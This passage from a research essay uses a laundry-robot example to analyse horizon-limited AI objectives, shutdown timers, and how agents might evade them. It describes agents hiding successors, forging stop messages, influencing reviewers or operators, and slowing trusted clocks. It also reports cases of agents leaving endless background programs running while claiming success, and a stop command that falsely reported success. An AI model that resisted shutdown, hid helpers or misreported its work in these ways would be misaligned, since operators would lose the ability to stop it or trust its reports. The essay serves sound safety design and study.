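Even if the diagram includes every path, a trained model may care about what happens after the last reward. Carlsmith thinks this becomes somewhat more likely as episodes get longer. A model trained on month-long episodes will have more practice at thinking about distant consequences, and some of the habits it forms could support goals with no time limit. He admits that this is partly a hazy intuition. Training still penalizes a model that gives up reward within the month for the sake of the far future, but not one that behaves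 well in training in order to serve that future.

Researchers have disagreed about how well such penalties work. In an online discussion, one argued that an agent which discounts reward step by step within an episode may naturally keep applying the same discount after the boundary, particularly if its episodes affect each other. Another replied that looking beyond the boundary would reduce the agent's reward in its current episode, so training should gradually remove the habit. That reply is convincing if the agent had to choose between present and later reward during training. In the gold-coin example, the two goals might never conflict during training, so training would not remove the habit.

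### Runs that people grade later

Language model agents are now commonly trained with a single reward at the end of the run. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), training on tasks with checkable answers typically doesn't discount later rewards. The agent's first action can therefore affect the reward as much as its last, so the incentivized episode covers at least the whole run. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the same arrangement for single answers. A reward model, a program that scores outputs, gives the whole answer one score when the language model produces a token that marks the end.

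Suppose an agent finishes some programming work on Monday, and a grader scores it on Friday. How much the delay matters depends on what the grader looks at:

| What the grader uses on Friday | What can still change the score after Monday |
|---|---|
| A locked copy of Monday's transcript | Changes to the grader |
| A transcript in a file that others can edit | Changes to the grader or the file |
| The program as it stands on Friday | Changes to the grader, or anything that alters the program |
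| Ratings from people who used the program | Anything that affects the program or those people |

By Carey's definition, the episode lasts until Friday in every row. The rows differ in how far the episode extends in space, from a stored file and a grader to everyone who used the program. If the transcript is locked, the agent has little to gain from what happens on Tuesday, but it still has a reason to write a transcript that will impress the grader.

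Automatic scoring can remove that particular reason, because it leaves no judge for the agent to persuade. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) computed every part of the reward from the record of the episode and the benchmark's scoring. Such a reward is only as good as the record, though, and it can't reflect consequences that come after the record ends.

A simulation can make some of those consequences happen sooner. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a simulated buying desk that includes customer retention and supplier reliability. In a real business, it might take months to learn whether a poor purchase had driven customers away. A simulator can run through those months before it gives the reward, so the episode can include the delayed effects without staying open to the outside world for months. But the agent learns about simulated customers,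 who may not behave like real ones.

### Memory that lasts between runs

Resetting the environment doesn't separate two episodes if the agent carries something from one to the next. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) gives a language model several attempts at the same task. The environment resets each time, but the full transcript of earlier attempts stays in the model's context window, so the model's actions in its first attempt can affect its reward in the third.

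That lets the model learn from its mistakes, but it also makes the choice of what to reward more important. Suppose the robot keeps a notebook and works ten minutes a day from Monday to Friday. If it spends two minutes on Monday working out a better way to fold sleeves, it folds two fewer shirts that day but one more on each of the next four days. If training credits Monday's actions only with Monday's shirts, the robot loses two points by experimenting. If training credits them with the whole week's shirts, the robot gains two points, and the incentivized episode is a week long even though the basket and the timer reset every night.

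The robot could also use the same notebook in less welcome ways, such as recording which compliments make its owner generous, for use on later days. If training credits each day separately, Krueger and colleagues' results with REINFORCE suggest that the robot may not learn to do this on purpose. But if the designers also keep whichever version of the robot does best on Fridays, they could favour versions that spent Monday studying the owner. Krueger and colleagues' game used agents with a single adjustable parameter, so it doesn't show how strong this effect would be in a large language model.

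Carlsmith recommends both examining the details of training and running experiments. In a simple experiment, designers would offer the robot a chance to give up one shirt today for ten extra tomorrow. If robots accept more often as training goes on, their incentivized episode may be longer than a day, or they may have learned a goal that extends past it. To tell these explanations apart, designers could rotate the robots between laundry rooms during training, so that another robot gets the ten shirts, and see whether the behaviour still develops.

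## Helpers that delay, fake or outlast the end

A laundry robot can create new ways for its actions to affect its reward by getting help from a second folding machine, a background program or an obliging neighbour. Even if the robot is locked out of the timer, the neighbour may have a key and be able to reach the timer for it.

Under a horizon-limited objective, the robot has a reason to use a helper only if the helper earns it points before its score is final. Some helpers can do that by delaying or faking the end of the episode. Others keep running after the episode ends, when nothing they do affects the score.

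### One helper under each end rule

A step count doesn't include the helper's work, so the robot gains from every shirt the helper folds before command 600. Limiting each helper to 600 commands doesn't cap the total if helpers can start more helpers. If each agent starts two others, down to five levels below the robot, there are 63 agents including the robot, with 37,800 commands between them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared coding agents with operating systems and found no limit on how deep such chains could go.

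A single step limit for the robot and everything it starts would prevent it from gaining extra steps through helpers, but the software has to recognise those helpers. *Quine* (2026) describes agents that run as ordinary operating-system processes and can start child processes. Each child gets a new process ID, so a counter tied to the parent's ID would miss the child's steps.

When an episode ends at a deadline, the robot gains if a helper slows the scoring program's clock. Starting a sub-agent may not give the robot access to that clock. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found in all 45 runs that a sub-agent could write outside its assigned folder if and only if its parent could. A robot without access to the clock would need a helper with its own permissions, such as a person or an outside service.

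That service might not need to change the clock. When a tool gave the coding agents a false time, they accepted it in all 15 runs. A false date in a file had no effect in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock. But these tests gave the false times to the agents, and the robot gains only if the scoring program gets its time from the same tool.

When a person controls the stop signal, a helper can try to influence that person. In the earlier example with seven shirts left, spending a minute hiding the button raised the robot's average from 4.9 shirts to 5.4. If a helper keeps the owner talking on the phone instead, the chance of a stop still falls to 10% but the robot loses no folding time, so its average rises to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. A helper that lets the agent avoid a stop while giving up little or nothing also weakens designs that rely on interference requiring a sacrifice,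 such as Thornley's neutral agents, which refuse to prolong a run only when they would have to give something up to do so.

Tests of whether models obey stop requests don't cover agents that prevent the request from being made. Biyani and colleagues point out that their evaluation would count an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the test environment, where the agent could influence whether a request arrives.

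A robot that loses a point a minute gains if a helper sends the stop signal. The helper may be able to make its message look like someone else's. In Codex CLI, a sub-agent could put a false sender's name in its report, and the name looked the same as a real one. The other two programs changed or wrapped the text so that the forgery stood out. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the false name changed what the parent agent did, but several models obeyed fake stop requests in tests by Biyani and colleagues.

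When finishing the task ends the episode, a helper can falsely confirm that the task is done. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for an accepted claim and loses 190 for a lie that is caught. It gains on average by lying if its owner catches fewer than one lie in twenty. If she normally catches one in ten, a lie loses 10 points on average, but if a second machine backs up the robot's claim and she then catches only one in twenty-five, a lie gains 2. Automatic reviewers may be open to this kind of influence. Claude Code and Codex CLI can each use a language model to approve or block the agent's actions, and both reviewers receive text that the agent wrote. Li and colleagues didn't try to win approval for anything harmful, so their results show that the agent's text can reach the reviewer, but not how well it would work as a way to influence the decision.

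A helper can also prevent the task from finishing. A robot rewarded for each shirt gains if a helper adds more laundry just before the basket is empty. If the agent decides when it is done, false information may be enough to keep it going. *LoopTrap* (2026) describes how outside text can corrupt an agent's judgement of its progress so that it never stops. In that case the helper may be harming the agent, which needn't gain anything from continuing.

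### Why the robot leaves its helpers running

The robot gets no reward for stopping a helper and may lose some by doing so. If the robot turns on a second folding machine at minute five, and turning it off would take ten seconds, enough time to fold a sixth of a shirt, the robot leaves it on.

The same reasoning applies to what the robot builds. It will write a program that runs forever if that is slightly quicker than writing one that stops at minute ten. A horizon-limited objective removes one reason to create long-lived helpers, but the robot may still create them when doing so saves effort.

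Few published cases describe helpers that outlast a run, and the clearest come from researchers' tests. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a user gave an agent called Ash a monitoring task. Ash wrote two background programs, a monitor and an updater, and reported "Setup Complete!" Both programs were loops with no stopping condition. When the user asked what would happen with ten such requests, Ash correctly listed the problems, including that the programs would be hard to stop later, but left the existing ones running. Another agent, Flux, set up a scheduled job that would check indefinitely for messages from Ash.

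In both cases, the agent made a permanent change to the owner's server during a short conversation, then reported success and moved on. This is good evidence that agents neglect to clean up after ordinary requests, but not that they create helpers to gain time or power. Neither agent was known to have a horizon-limited objective.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives a reason to expect advanced agents to keep control of their sub-agents. An agent usually does better with sub-agents that it can stop and reassign, so it should be willing to use some resources to keep that control. At minute two, the robot may well want a machine that it can switch from shirts to towels, but by minute nine it has hardly any time left to use that control. The incentive is therefore weakest for the helpers most likely to outlast the episode. Once the robot is off, its control also doesn't help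 the owner unless the owner can use it too.

### Trading the future for help now

John Wentworth, replying to Dalrymple's shutdown timer, described a case in which the robot has a reason to build something long-lived even though it values nothing after minute ten. Other agents nearby may care about next year and be able to help in the next ten minutes. The robot could create a child AI that outlives it and seizes resources over the long term, and offer those future resources to another agent in return for help with the laundry. If building the child takes two minutes, in which the robot could have folded two shirts, and the other agent folds five, three more shirts get folded.

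Dalrymple agreed, and added trade to his list of the timer's limits. An agent with no time limit has a reason to seek lasting power in almost any setting. The timer avoids adding that reason, but it doesn't address reasons that come from the task or from other agents. He gave imitation as another example, since a robot rewarded for acting like a person may copy that person's long-term plans.

Another reader complained that someone can always break a safety scheme by inventing an environment for that purpose. This is a fair warning against treating every counterexample as likely. Wentworth's version is also demanding, because the other agent has to trust that it will get something in return. The robot has no reason to keep a promise once the ten minutes are over, so a careful partner would want the child AI to exist before folding anything, and few laundry robots could build one in time.

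But the robot doesn't need a child AI if it already has something lasting to trade. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes authority persistence, in which an agent keeps credentials or permission to act after the original interaction. Suppose the robot knows the code to its owner's front door. The code is no use to the robot after minute ten and takes only seconds to reveal, so the robot would gain by giving it to a burglar in exchange for folding one shirt. An agent that cared about next year might want to keep the code. A short horizon can therefore make an agent more willing to give others lasting power.

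Dalrymple's reply correctly describes what his timer does. But trade is a more serious gap than the example of the child AI suggests, particularly for software agents that hold passwords and deal with other agents. The danger depends on what long-lived things the agent can give away, and a designer can restrict those without changing the agent's horizon.

Another reply to Wentworth suggested that no long-lived partner is necessary, because many agents with short horizons might trade with one another in a way that makes the whole network pursue power over a long period. Suppose one robot trades the door code for a shirt at minute nine, the buyer resells the code at minute fourteen, and the next buyer resells it at minute twenty. The code stays in circulation even though none of them cares about next year.

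This could work if the agents' episodes overlap and each buyer expects either to use the code or to find another buyer. If the code were useful only for resale and everyone knew that trading would stop at five o'clock, the last agent wouldn't buy it, so the one before wouldn't either, and so on back to the first. Preventing contact between agents would also stop the trading. Such networks are possible in principle, but there is no evidence yet that they form.

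Other readers objected that the timer doesn't stop the robot from building a successor with no time limit. One of them admitted that the incentive to build one wasn't clear, but noted that the timer discourages only the robot from staying on. Dalrymple's point that the timer adds no new incentive is a good answer to the claim that the robot will want an unlimited successor, but it doesn't address the case where the robot builds one because that is the easiest way to get the laundry folded. A capable successor with goals of its own can do as much harm as one that the robot built on purpose.

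### A successor built in secret

Thornley's same-length preferences are meant to stop an agent from giving anything up for a longer run. One critic asked what would happen if a paperclip-making agent with these preferences secretly built a successor that the shutdown button didn't affect. The critic argued that even a neutral agent could do better by hiding the successor than by building it openly, despite the effort that hiding it takes.

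Suppose there is plenty of laundry and the owner may stop the robot at minute three or minute ten. The robot can turn on a machine that folds one shirt per minute from minute three onwards. Turning it on takes no time, but hiding it takes a minute. The robot counts only shirts folded before its own shutdown.

| Plan | Shirts if stopped at minute 3 | Shirts if stopped at minute 10, and the owner unplugs half of the machines she sees | Shirts if stopped at minute 10, and the owner leaves the machine alone |
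|---|---|---|---|
| Start the machine openly | 3 | 10 + 3.5 = 13.5 | 10 + 7 = 17 |
| Start it in secret | 2 | 9 + 7 = 16 | 9 + 7 = 16 |

If the owner leaves the machine alone, openness is better at both run lengths, so a neutral robot won't hide the machine. If she unplugs half of the machines she sees, secrecy is better in the ten-minute run and openness is better at the other length, so neutrality alone doesn't settle the choice. A robot that weighted the two lengths equally would then choose secrecy, which averages 9 shirts against 8.25 for openness.

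Thornley called this a nice point and said he planned to think more about such cases. He first answered that if people leave the agent on after it acts openly, that is good news for the agent, because it suggests they are willing to cooperate. The critic replied that it is extremely unclear why people would leave an agent on after seeing it do something very bad, so nobody can say what else they would do. In a later discussion, Thornley added that secrecy helps only if people would fight the agent's project without shutting the agent down, which he thought unlikely because an agent that doesn't resist is easy to shut down.

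That argument is convincing when the robot builds something alarming, such as a weapon, because an owner who found it would probably switch off both. It is weaker for helpers that look harmless, because an owner may unplug a noisy folding machine but let the robot finish the shirts she needs tonight. In the example, openness does better in the ten-minute run only if she leaves the machine alone more than six times in seven. Ten-minute runs may be rare, but that doesn't strengthen the argument, because a neutral agent ignores how likely each length is.

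Thornley also argues that an agent could easily make a successor by copying itself, but an exact copy would be neutral too. Building a different agent of similar ability would probably require training, which people could watch for, and the first agent would have its own trouble getting the new one to do what it wanted. This is a good argument about powerful successors, but it doesn't cover simple ones, such as the folding machine or Ash's endless loops, which aren't copies and required no training.

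He also suggests training agents not to care about anything after their own shutdown, which is the assumption behind the table. Helpers that accept shutdown and helpers that resist it behave differently only once people want them to stop. If people stop the main agent at about that time, it has little reason to prefer either kind, so it may build whichever is easier to make, even if that kind resists shutdown.

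Thornley describes another case, in which an agent builds a guard in advance that will protect it from shutdown only if things turn out well. Suppose the laundry robot has folded two shirts and is waiting for a second basket, which is equally likely to hold three shirts or none. If the basket is empty, the owner lets the robot stay on until minute ten. If it holds shirts, there is an 80% chance that she stops the robot at minute three and folds them herself. A guard could cut that chance to 20%.

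If the robot is stopped early, it folds two shirts with or without the guard. Among runs that reach minute ten, the guard raises the share that had more shirts to fold, so the average rises from 2.5 shirts to 3.3. The robot has no more laundry than before, but if it judges each run length separately, a guard that doesn't reduce its folding looks worthwhile. Thornley's answer is that such guards will usually reduce what the agent gets done. If this one meant folding one fewer shirt, the averages would be 1 and 2.3, which is worse than having no guard at both lengths. With the two lengths weighted equally, a loss of more than about 0.4 shirts is enough to make the guard not worthwhile. This answer works well for a metal guard, but a short program might reduce folding by much less.

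### Waiting for every helper to stop

The obvious fix is to count an episode as over only when all the agent's helpers have stopped. *Human Control* (2023) defines shutdown to cover the AI system "and any subagents". It also distinguishes the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. If a robot starts machines at minute two that it can't stop, it may obey at minute ten and still fail to shut down in this sense.

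Keeping the score open until everything has stopped gives the robot a new way to delay the end. A robot that earns points for each shirt could leave a tiny program running and keep earning them for as long as there was laundry. In *Quine*, a parent process can either wait for its children to finish or leave them in the background and finish without them. If it waits, one child that never finishes can keep it waiting forever.

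Designers can avoid this by closing the score at minute ten and counting any helper still running as a failure to shut down. With the shutdown timer's penalty of 200 points, a helper with a 1% chance of failing to stop loses the robot two points on average. The robot then has reason to start the helper only if the helper will fold more than two shirts, and to spend time making it easier to stop. The rule also discourages the robot from leaving a guard to check that the robot is off, because a guard still working after minute ten would incur the penalty too.

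The robot would then gain by using helpers that the definition doesn't cover. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes an agent that builds cars and loses reward if its sub-agents keep building them after a stop command. The penalty counts only finished cars, so it creates no incentive to give a stop function to a sub-agent that makes only engines.

A definition that is too broad causes different trouble. If every running machine in the house counts, the robot has a reason to switch off the owner's dryer, or her freezer. The rule has to identify what the robot started, and that becomes harder as helpers become less like programs:

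| Helper | Where a checker could look | What it takes to end it |
|---|---|---|
| A running program | The operating system's list of processes | One command, if it reaches the right program |
| A scheduled job | The computer's schedule, because nothing runs between jobs | Deleting the entry |
| An order for detergent | The supplier's records | The supplier's agreement |
| A neighbour whom the robot persuaded | Nowhere reliable | Changing the neighbour's mind |

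A search for running programs at minute ten would miss Flux's scheduled job if the job was between checks for messages. Li and colleagues found that a scheduled task in Claude Code still existed when they resumed a saved session, although it didn't run in the non-interactive mode they tested. No sensible rule could keep an episode open until the neighbour forgot what the robot told him.

Even ordinary programs are hard to track if the checker relies on the agent's own software. Li and colleagues asked each of the three coding agents five times to stop a background task. Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the program kept running. The operating system had reassigned it to a different parent process, so it no longer appeared among the agent's child processes. Codex CLI stopped the right program every time. Gemini CLI could list background programs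 but had no tool for stopping them, and its labels referred to an outer shell instead of the program running inside it.

All three used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so the differences came from the software around it. The results apply to particular versions. The researchers have notified the companies and recommend a task label that covers a process and all its descendants.

They found the surviving program by inspecting the container from outside instead of relying on the agent's report. An outside check is much better evidence than the report that the helpers have stopped, but it can still miss some. In another of their tests, periodic samples of the process list missed one of fifteen short-lived helper programs.

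An operator could avoid the search by deleting the whole container at minute ten. That would end every program and scheduled job inside it, including any nobody had found, and no helper inside could keep the container running. It wouldn't end a job on another computer, cancel the detergent or change the neighbour's mind. For those effects, designers have to restrict what the robot can start, for example by allowing only orders the owner can cancel, or by giving it permissions that lapse unless someone renews them.

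## What a tamper-resistant deadline requires

The laundry robot's ten-minute deadline has to be part of both its objective and the machinery around it. Under the objective, nothing that happens after the deadline earns points. The machinery cuts the power at the deadline regardless of the robot's goal, which is necessary because training may leave the robot with a different goal from the one its designers intended. The objective still matters because a robot that gains by defeating the cutoff has a reason to look for a way to do so.

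### When the two ends fall at different moments

Suppose a relay, an electrically controlled switch, cuts the power to the robot's motors. Whether the robot gains by disabling the relay depends on when its score closes:

| Score closes | Relay cuts the power | What the robot gains by keeping the power on |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 10 | Minute 10 | Nothing |
| Minute 10 | Minute 12 | Nothing, but it has two minutes that its objective doesn't cover |
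| Minute 12 | Minute 10 | Up to two shirts |

If the score closes two minutes after the power cut, an attempt that loses the robot half a shirt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above one in four. If the gap is only six seconds, success gains a tenth of a shirt, so the same attempt is never worthwhile.

Scoring and power can't end at exactly the same moment, because separate devices time them. Designers should therefore end scoring slightly before the relay cuts the power, by more than the largest possible difference between the clocks. The gap should still be short, because during it the robot has power but no reason to use that power carefully. A shutdown timer gives the robot a reason to be off before the gap begins, so the relay matters only if the robot's goal or clock is wrong.

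### Five requirements

A limited horizon is no safeguard if the agent can move the end, if it doubts that the end has come, if something else carries on for it, or if later events can still change its score. It also fails if the mechanism breaks and nothing stops the agent. A deadline therefore has to meet five requirements:

1. The agent can't move the deadline in either direction. If the time limit is in a file that the robot can edit, the robot can turn ten minutes into twenty.
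2. The agent can observe the deadline well enough to have little doubt about it. Suppose the robot loses 200 points for being late, and its clock's error has a standard deviation of two minutes instead of the earlier ten seconds. It should then plan to finish its last shirt more than five minutes early, which wastes half its time. Without the penalty, it would make the opposite mistake and keep folding.
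3. The deadline covers helpers. If the relay cuts the power only to the robot, a second folding machine on another socket keeps running.
4. The reward closes before the agent's effects can spread. If the robot can send messages at minute two and its score closes at minute ten, it can gain by asking a neighbour to come and fold. Holding its outgoing messages until the score is final would remove that gain, as BoMAI's sealed room is meant to do.
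5. When the mechanism fails, the agent stops. If the relay needs a radio signal to cut the power, a flat battery in the transmitter leaves the robot running. If the relay needs a signal to keep the power on, the same flat battery stops it.

Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. Hiding the clock would make it harder to tamper with, but would leave the robot unsure of the time. A display that the robot can read but not set avoids this conflict.

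Stopping on failure is also safe only if the agent has no incentive to stop. A robot that loses a point a minute could break the transmitter to end its episode with a full basket and stop losing points. Its designers must also ensure that ending early is worth no more than carrying on.

### Timers and counters

Engineers have long used watchdog timers to restart computers that crash. The timer counts down with each tick of a clock and restarts the processor when it reaches zero. A working program keeps resetting the timer, so the processor restarts only when the program has stopped working. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) describes a software version, in which one process checks for regular signals that another is still running, and warns against assuming that a watchdog can't fail.

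A watchdog stops a program that breaks by accident, but a program can deliberately keep running by reloading the counter. *The Grenade Timer* (Stajano and Anderson, 2000) proposes a counter that nothing can reload once it is running. The operating system sets the number of ticks and starts the countdown, and from then on even the operating system can't postpone the restart. The design needs little more than a counter, so it would suit cheap processors that have no other way to limit a guest program.

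The timer lets the guest program trigger the restart early, so that it can hand back control when it has finished. This is convenient when the agent gains by delaying the end of its episode, but an agent that gains by ending it early could exploit the feature.

Stajano and Anderson also point out that the code that runs after the restart needs protection, because if the guest program could replace that code, the restart would give control back to the guest. The robot's designers have the same problem if the robot rewrites its startup program at minute nine and someone later switches the power back on. The timer controls only the processor it is wired to, so it doesn't stop a helper on another computer.

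Some tasks need a deadline that a trusted party can extend. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes an authenticated watchdog for small networked devices, which only a central computer, the hub, can postpone:

1. The device generates a random number and sends it to the hub.
2. If the hub agrees to an extension, it signs a ticket that contains the number.
3. The watchdog checks the signature and the number, and restarts its countdown only if both are right.

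The device can't reuse an old ticket because it contains the wrong number. Where the hardware can count only one minute, the design counts ten of them to get a ten-minute limit. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* explains that if valid tickets stop arriving, the watchdog resets the device and a recovery procedure takes over. Failure therefore stops the agent, as required. The agent also can't postpone the deadline alone, although it might still persuade whoever runs the hub to postpone it.

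A hardware monotonic counter can go up but never down, even after a loss of power. It can record which permissions an agent has already used, so that a restart doesn't make an old one valid again. A step count kept in such a counter would also survive a crash. But the counter can't measure ten minutes, because it changes only when something increments it.

### Permissions that lapse

A lease is a permission that expires after a set term unless its holder renews it. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) developed the idea for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. A computer with a ten-second lease on a file can use its copy for ten seconds without checking whether the file has changed. The server won't change the file until every leaseholder agrees or every lease has run out. If a leaseholder crashes, the server waits a few seconds for the lease to run out and then carries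 on.

The robot's motor controller could run the motors only while it holds a valid ten-minute lease from a computer that the robot can't reach. If that computer crashed or the cable broke, no new leases would arrive, and the robot would stop when the current one expired. Checking the lease can't be left to the robot's own program, because it could ignore the result.

The two sides start timing at slightly different moments and use different clocks, so the holder has to treat its lease as shorter than the granter does:

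holder's term = granter's term − message time − allowance for clock error

Suppose each clock may be wrong by 100 parts per million, or 0.0001 seconds in every second. Over a ten-minute lease, one clock errs by at most

600 × 0.0001 = 0.06 seconds

which is long enough to fold about a thousandth of a shirt. In the worst case, the holder's clock is slow and the granter's is fast, and they disagree by about 0.12 seconds. An allowance of that size makes the lease safe against drift.

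Only some clock errors are dangerous. Gray and Cheriton explain that a holder with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired by the granter's clock, and a granter with a fast clock may act too soon. With the opposite errors, the holder just gives up its lease early.

Short leases limit the damage from a lost connection. If the robot had to renew a lease every ten seconds, someone who wanted to stop it could withhold the next renewal and wait ten seconds at most. But if the computer renews the lease automatically unless someone objects, an unnoticed fault leaves the robot running. If a person approves each renewal instead, the robot has a reason to influence that person. A fixed ten-minute deadline avoids both problems because it needs no renewals.

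The deadline must also survive a restart. In Gray and Cheriton's design, a server that has lost its lease records in a crash waits for the longest term it had granted before it changes any file. The robot's lease computer needs a record that survives a crash. Otherwise, a robot that can crash the computer may get a second ten minutes. A monotonic counter could protect that record.

Leases can also cover helpers. *T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) requires the holder's lease to fall entirely within the term measured by the granter. If designers apply the same rule whenever the robot passes a permission to a folding machine, the machine's lease has to end no later than the robot's. The rule works for any helper that can't operate without a lease, but not for a neighbour who has agreed to help.

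Checking a lease and acting on it have to happen together. Otherwise, the motor controller could find the lease valid one second before the deadline, stall for a minute, and then carry out the approved command after the deadline. Trach and colleagues prevent this by combining the check and the action into one operation, which the processor cancels if anything interrupts it.

### Clocks that someone slows on purpose

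Gray and Cheriton assumed that clocks might drift but that nobody would tamper with them. Trach and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the operating system, the software that manages everything else on a computer. Their design uses an enclave, a part of a processor that protects a program and its data even from the operating system. An agent that had taken over the rest of the computer still couldn't edit a deadline stored in the enclave.

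But an enclave may not have a clock it can trust. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, note that Intel's function for giving enclaves trusted time has been deprecated since 2020, and that the processor feature T-Lease used to join its checks and actions has also been deprecated.

If the enclave requests the time from the operating system, the operating system can delay the reply. A reading of nine minutes then shows that at least nine minutes have passed, but the reading could be an hour old when it arrives. A deadline requires the opposite guarantee, that no more than a certain time has passed.

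*Triad* (2023) describes a system meant to solve this with a group of enclaves that check their clocks against one another and against an outside time server. The system also compares two local measurements of elapsed time and shuts down the enclave if they differ by more than 5%. Shutting down is the right response for a deadline, but the 5% tolerance is generous, since it allows a difference of 30 seconds over ten minutes.

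Bettinger and colleagues built their own version of Triad and found that an attacker on one machine could make its enclave's clock run slow by delaying messages. At the rates they report, an uncorrected clock would be wrong by these amounts after ten minutes:

| Clock | Rate of error | Error after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard limit for clocks set over a network | 15 parts per million | 0.009 seconds |
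| Triad without an attack | about 110 parts per million | 0.07 seconds |
| Triad with one clock slowed on purpose | 91,000 parts per million | 55 seconds |
| A security chip misconfigured by its owner | up to 325,000 parts per million | 3 minutes 15 seconds |

Engineers can measure accidental drift in advance, and it doesn't favour anyone, so a small allowance is enough. Someone who tampers with a clock chooses the direction that helps them and the largest error that the checks will miss. They may also be able to correct the clock just before each check. An allowance of 0.12 seconds doesn't cover an error of 55 seconds, and a larger allowance lets an attacker get away with a larger error, so the mechanism itself has to limit the clock's error.

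Frequent checks are one way to limit a clock's error. In the attack on Triad, the slowed clock reached its full rate of error only when its enclave could go minutes without checking with the others. When interruptions forced the enclave to check every second or so, the clock stayed within about 0.15 seconds.

Triad was also vulnerable because its enclaves adopted the latest time that any of them reported, so one fast clock could set the others ahead. A robot that loses points every minute would benefit from this, because its episode would end early.

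*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that addresses both attacks. An enclave treats its clock as unreliable after every interruption, or after 1.5 seconds without one, and provides no timestamps until enough other enclaves agree with its clock. The enclaves compare clocks but never change one to match another, so a fast clock can't spread its error. In a test with one of three enclaves under attack, that enclave's clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the right time, but it could provide timestamps only 60% of the time.

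This is good evidence that the new design stops the known attacks on Triad. But the researchers ran the attack on a single server, and the design assumes the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines. An agent that had taken over most of them could defeat the comparison.

The loss of service is harmless only if the relay needs a recent trusted timestamp to keep the power on, so that blocking the timestamps stops the robot. If the relay instead waits for a timestamp of minute ten before it cuts the power, blocking them keeps the robot running. Bettinger and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the time service to stay available, which fits the robot only under the first design.

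Some processors give protected software better access to time. ARM's TrustZone includes a secure counter and timer, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks. But any program that needs the trusted time has to run inside the protected area, so more code must be free of mistakes. Newer Intel and AMD designs protect the clock of an entire virtual machine, with a similar drawback.

A local clock also needs a source for the correct time. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes an experimental protocol for computers that may start without the correct time. A computer sends a new random number to a time server, and the server signs a reply that contains the number and the current time. Nobody can substitute yesterday's reply, because it would contain a different number. Someone can still delay the reply. If it takes two seconds to arrive, the time in it may be up to two seconds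 old. The computer can reject slow replies, but it needs some clock of its own to measure the delay.

Computers can also use Roughtime to report time servers that contradict each other. The IESG, which approves internet standards, has approved the protocol for publication as an experimental specification. Roughtime would help the robot be sure of the time and give the relay a time source that the robot can't forge, but it doesn't stop anything by itself.

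### Puzzles that take time to solve

A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic way to mark a delay without a clock. It hides a message behind a long calculation. In the best-known version, the solver starts with a number x and squares it T times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are hardly faster than one. The person who sets the puzzle knows the two prime factors of N and can use them to get the result with much less computation.

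A verifiable delay function requires a similar chain of steps, but also produces a short proof that the answer is right. Anyone can check the proof quickly without repeating the calculation.

Both show that someone has done a certain amount of work in sequence, but not how long it took. A machine that does a million squarings a second takes ten minutes to do 600 million. A machine twice as fast takes five minutes, and one that someone pauses halfway may take a day. If designers know the speed of the fastest available machine, a correct answer shows that at least a certain amount of time has passed.

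The puzzle helps against an agent that gains by ending its episode early. A robot that loses a point a minute couldn't claim after two minutes that ten had passed, because it wouldn't have the answer yet. An agent that gains by prolonging the episode can leave the puzzle unsolved, so the puzzle doesn't constrain it. Although a puzzle can delay an agent's access to a key, it can't revoke a key the agent already has.

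### AI chips with licences that run out

Several proposals would put something like a lease on the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. They are meant for governments that want to control who uses the chips, so the party they restrain is the chip's owner. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, gives a detailed version called offline licensing. A regulator issues a small signed file that allows one chip to run for a stated number of clock cycles. The chip then does the following:

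1. It checks the regulator's signature and confirms that the licence is for this chip.
2. It checks that the licence's number is higher than any it has used before, and records the new number.
3. It adds the permitted cycles to its allowance and subtracts them as it runs.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, it halts until it has another valid licence.

Petrie's example licence limits computation rather than time. It allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. At half that speed, the licence would last nearly twelve days.

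The chip halts when it has no licence, which meets the requirement that failure stops the agent. A counter that can't go down records the used numbers, so no one can use a licence twice. But Petrie suggests that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for such a counter, which would limit how many licences a chip could use in its lifetime.

He lists other limits. Owners could save up licences, and ten of the example size would run a chip for nearly two months after the regulator had stopped issuing them. He suggests that, before issuing new licences, regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old ones. Someone with a stolen signing key could forge licences that look real, and a version that relied only on firmware, the chip's built-in software, would be open to physical tampering. He thinks such tampering would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

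Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year in the best case, with more secure hardware following in two to four years. Work in 2025 still treated the idea as a proposal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords. When one expired, the chip would shut down or run at reduced capacity. Reduced capacity is a much weaker way to end an episode, because an agent on a slow chip can still act. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting governments halt AI development by refusing to renew licences, and warns that well-resourced groups may be able to tamper with firmware.

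These licences wouldn't provide the laundry robot's deadline, because six days is far too long and they don't affect when the robot's score closes. They do cover every program on the chip, including helpers that nobody has found, but not helpers on other chips.

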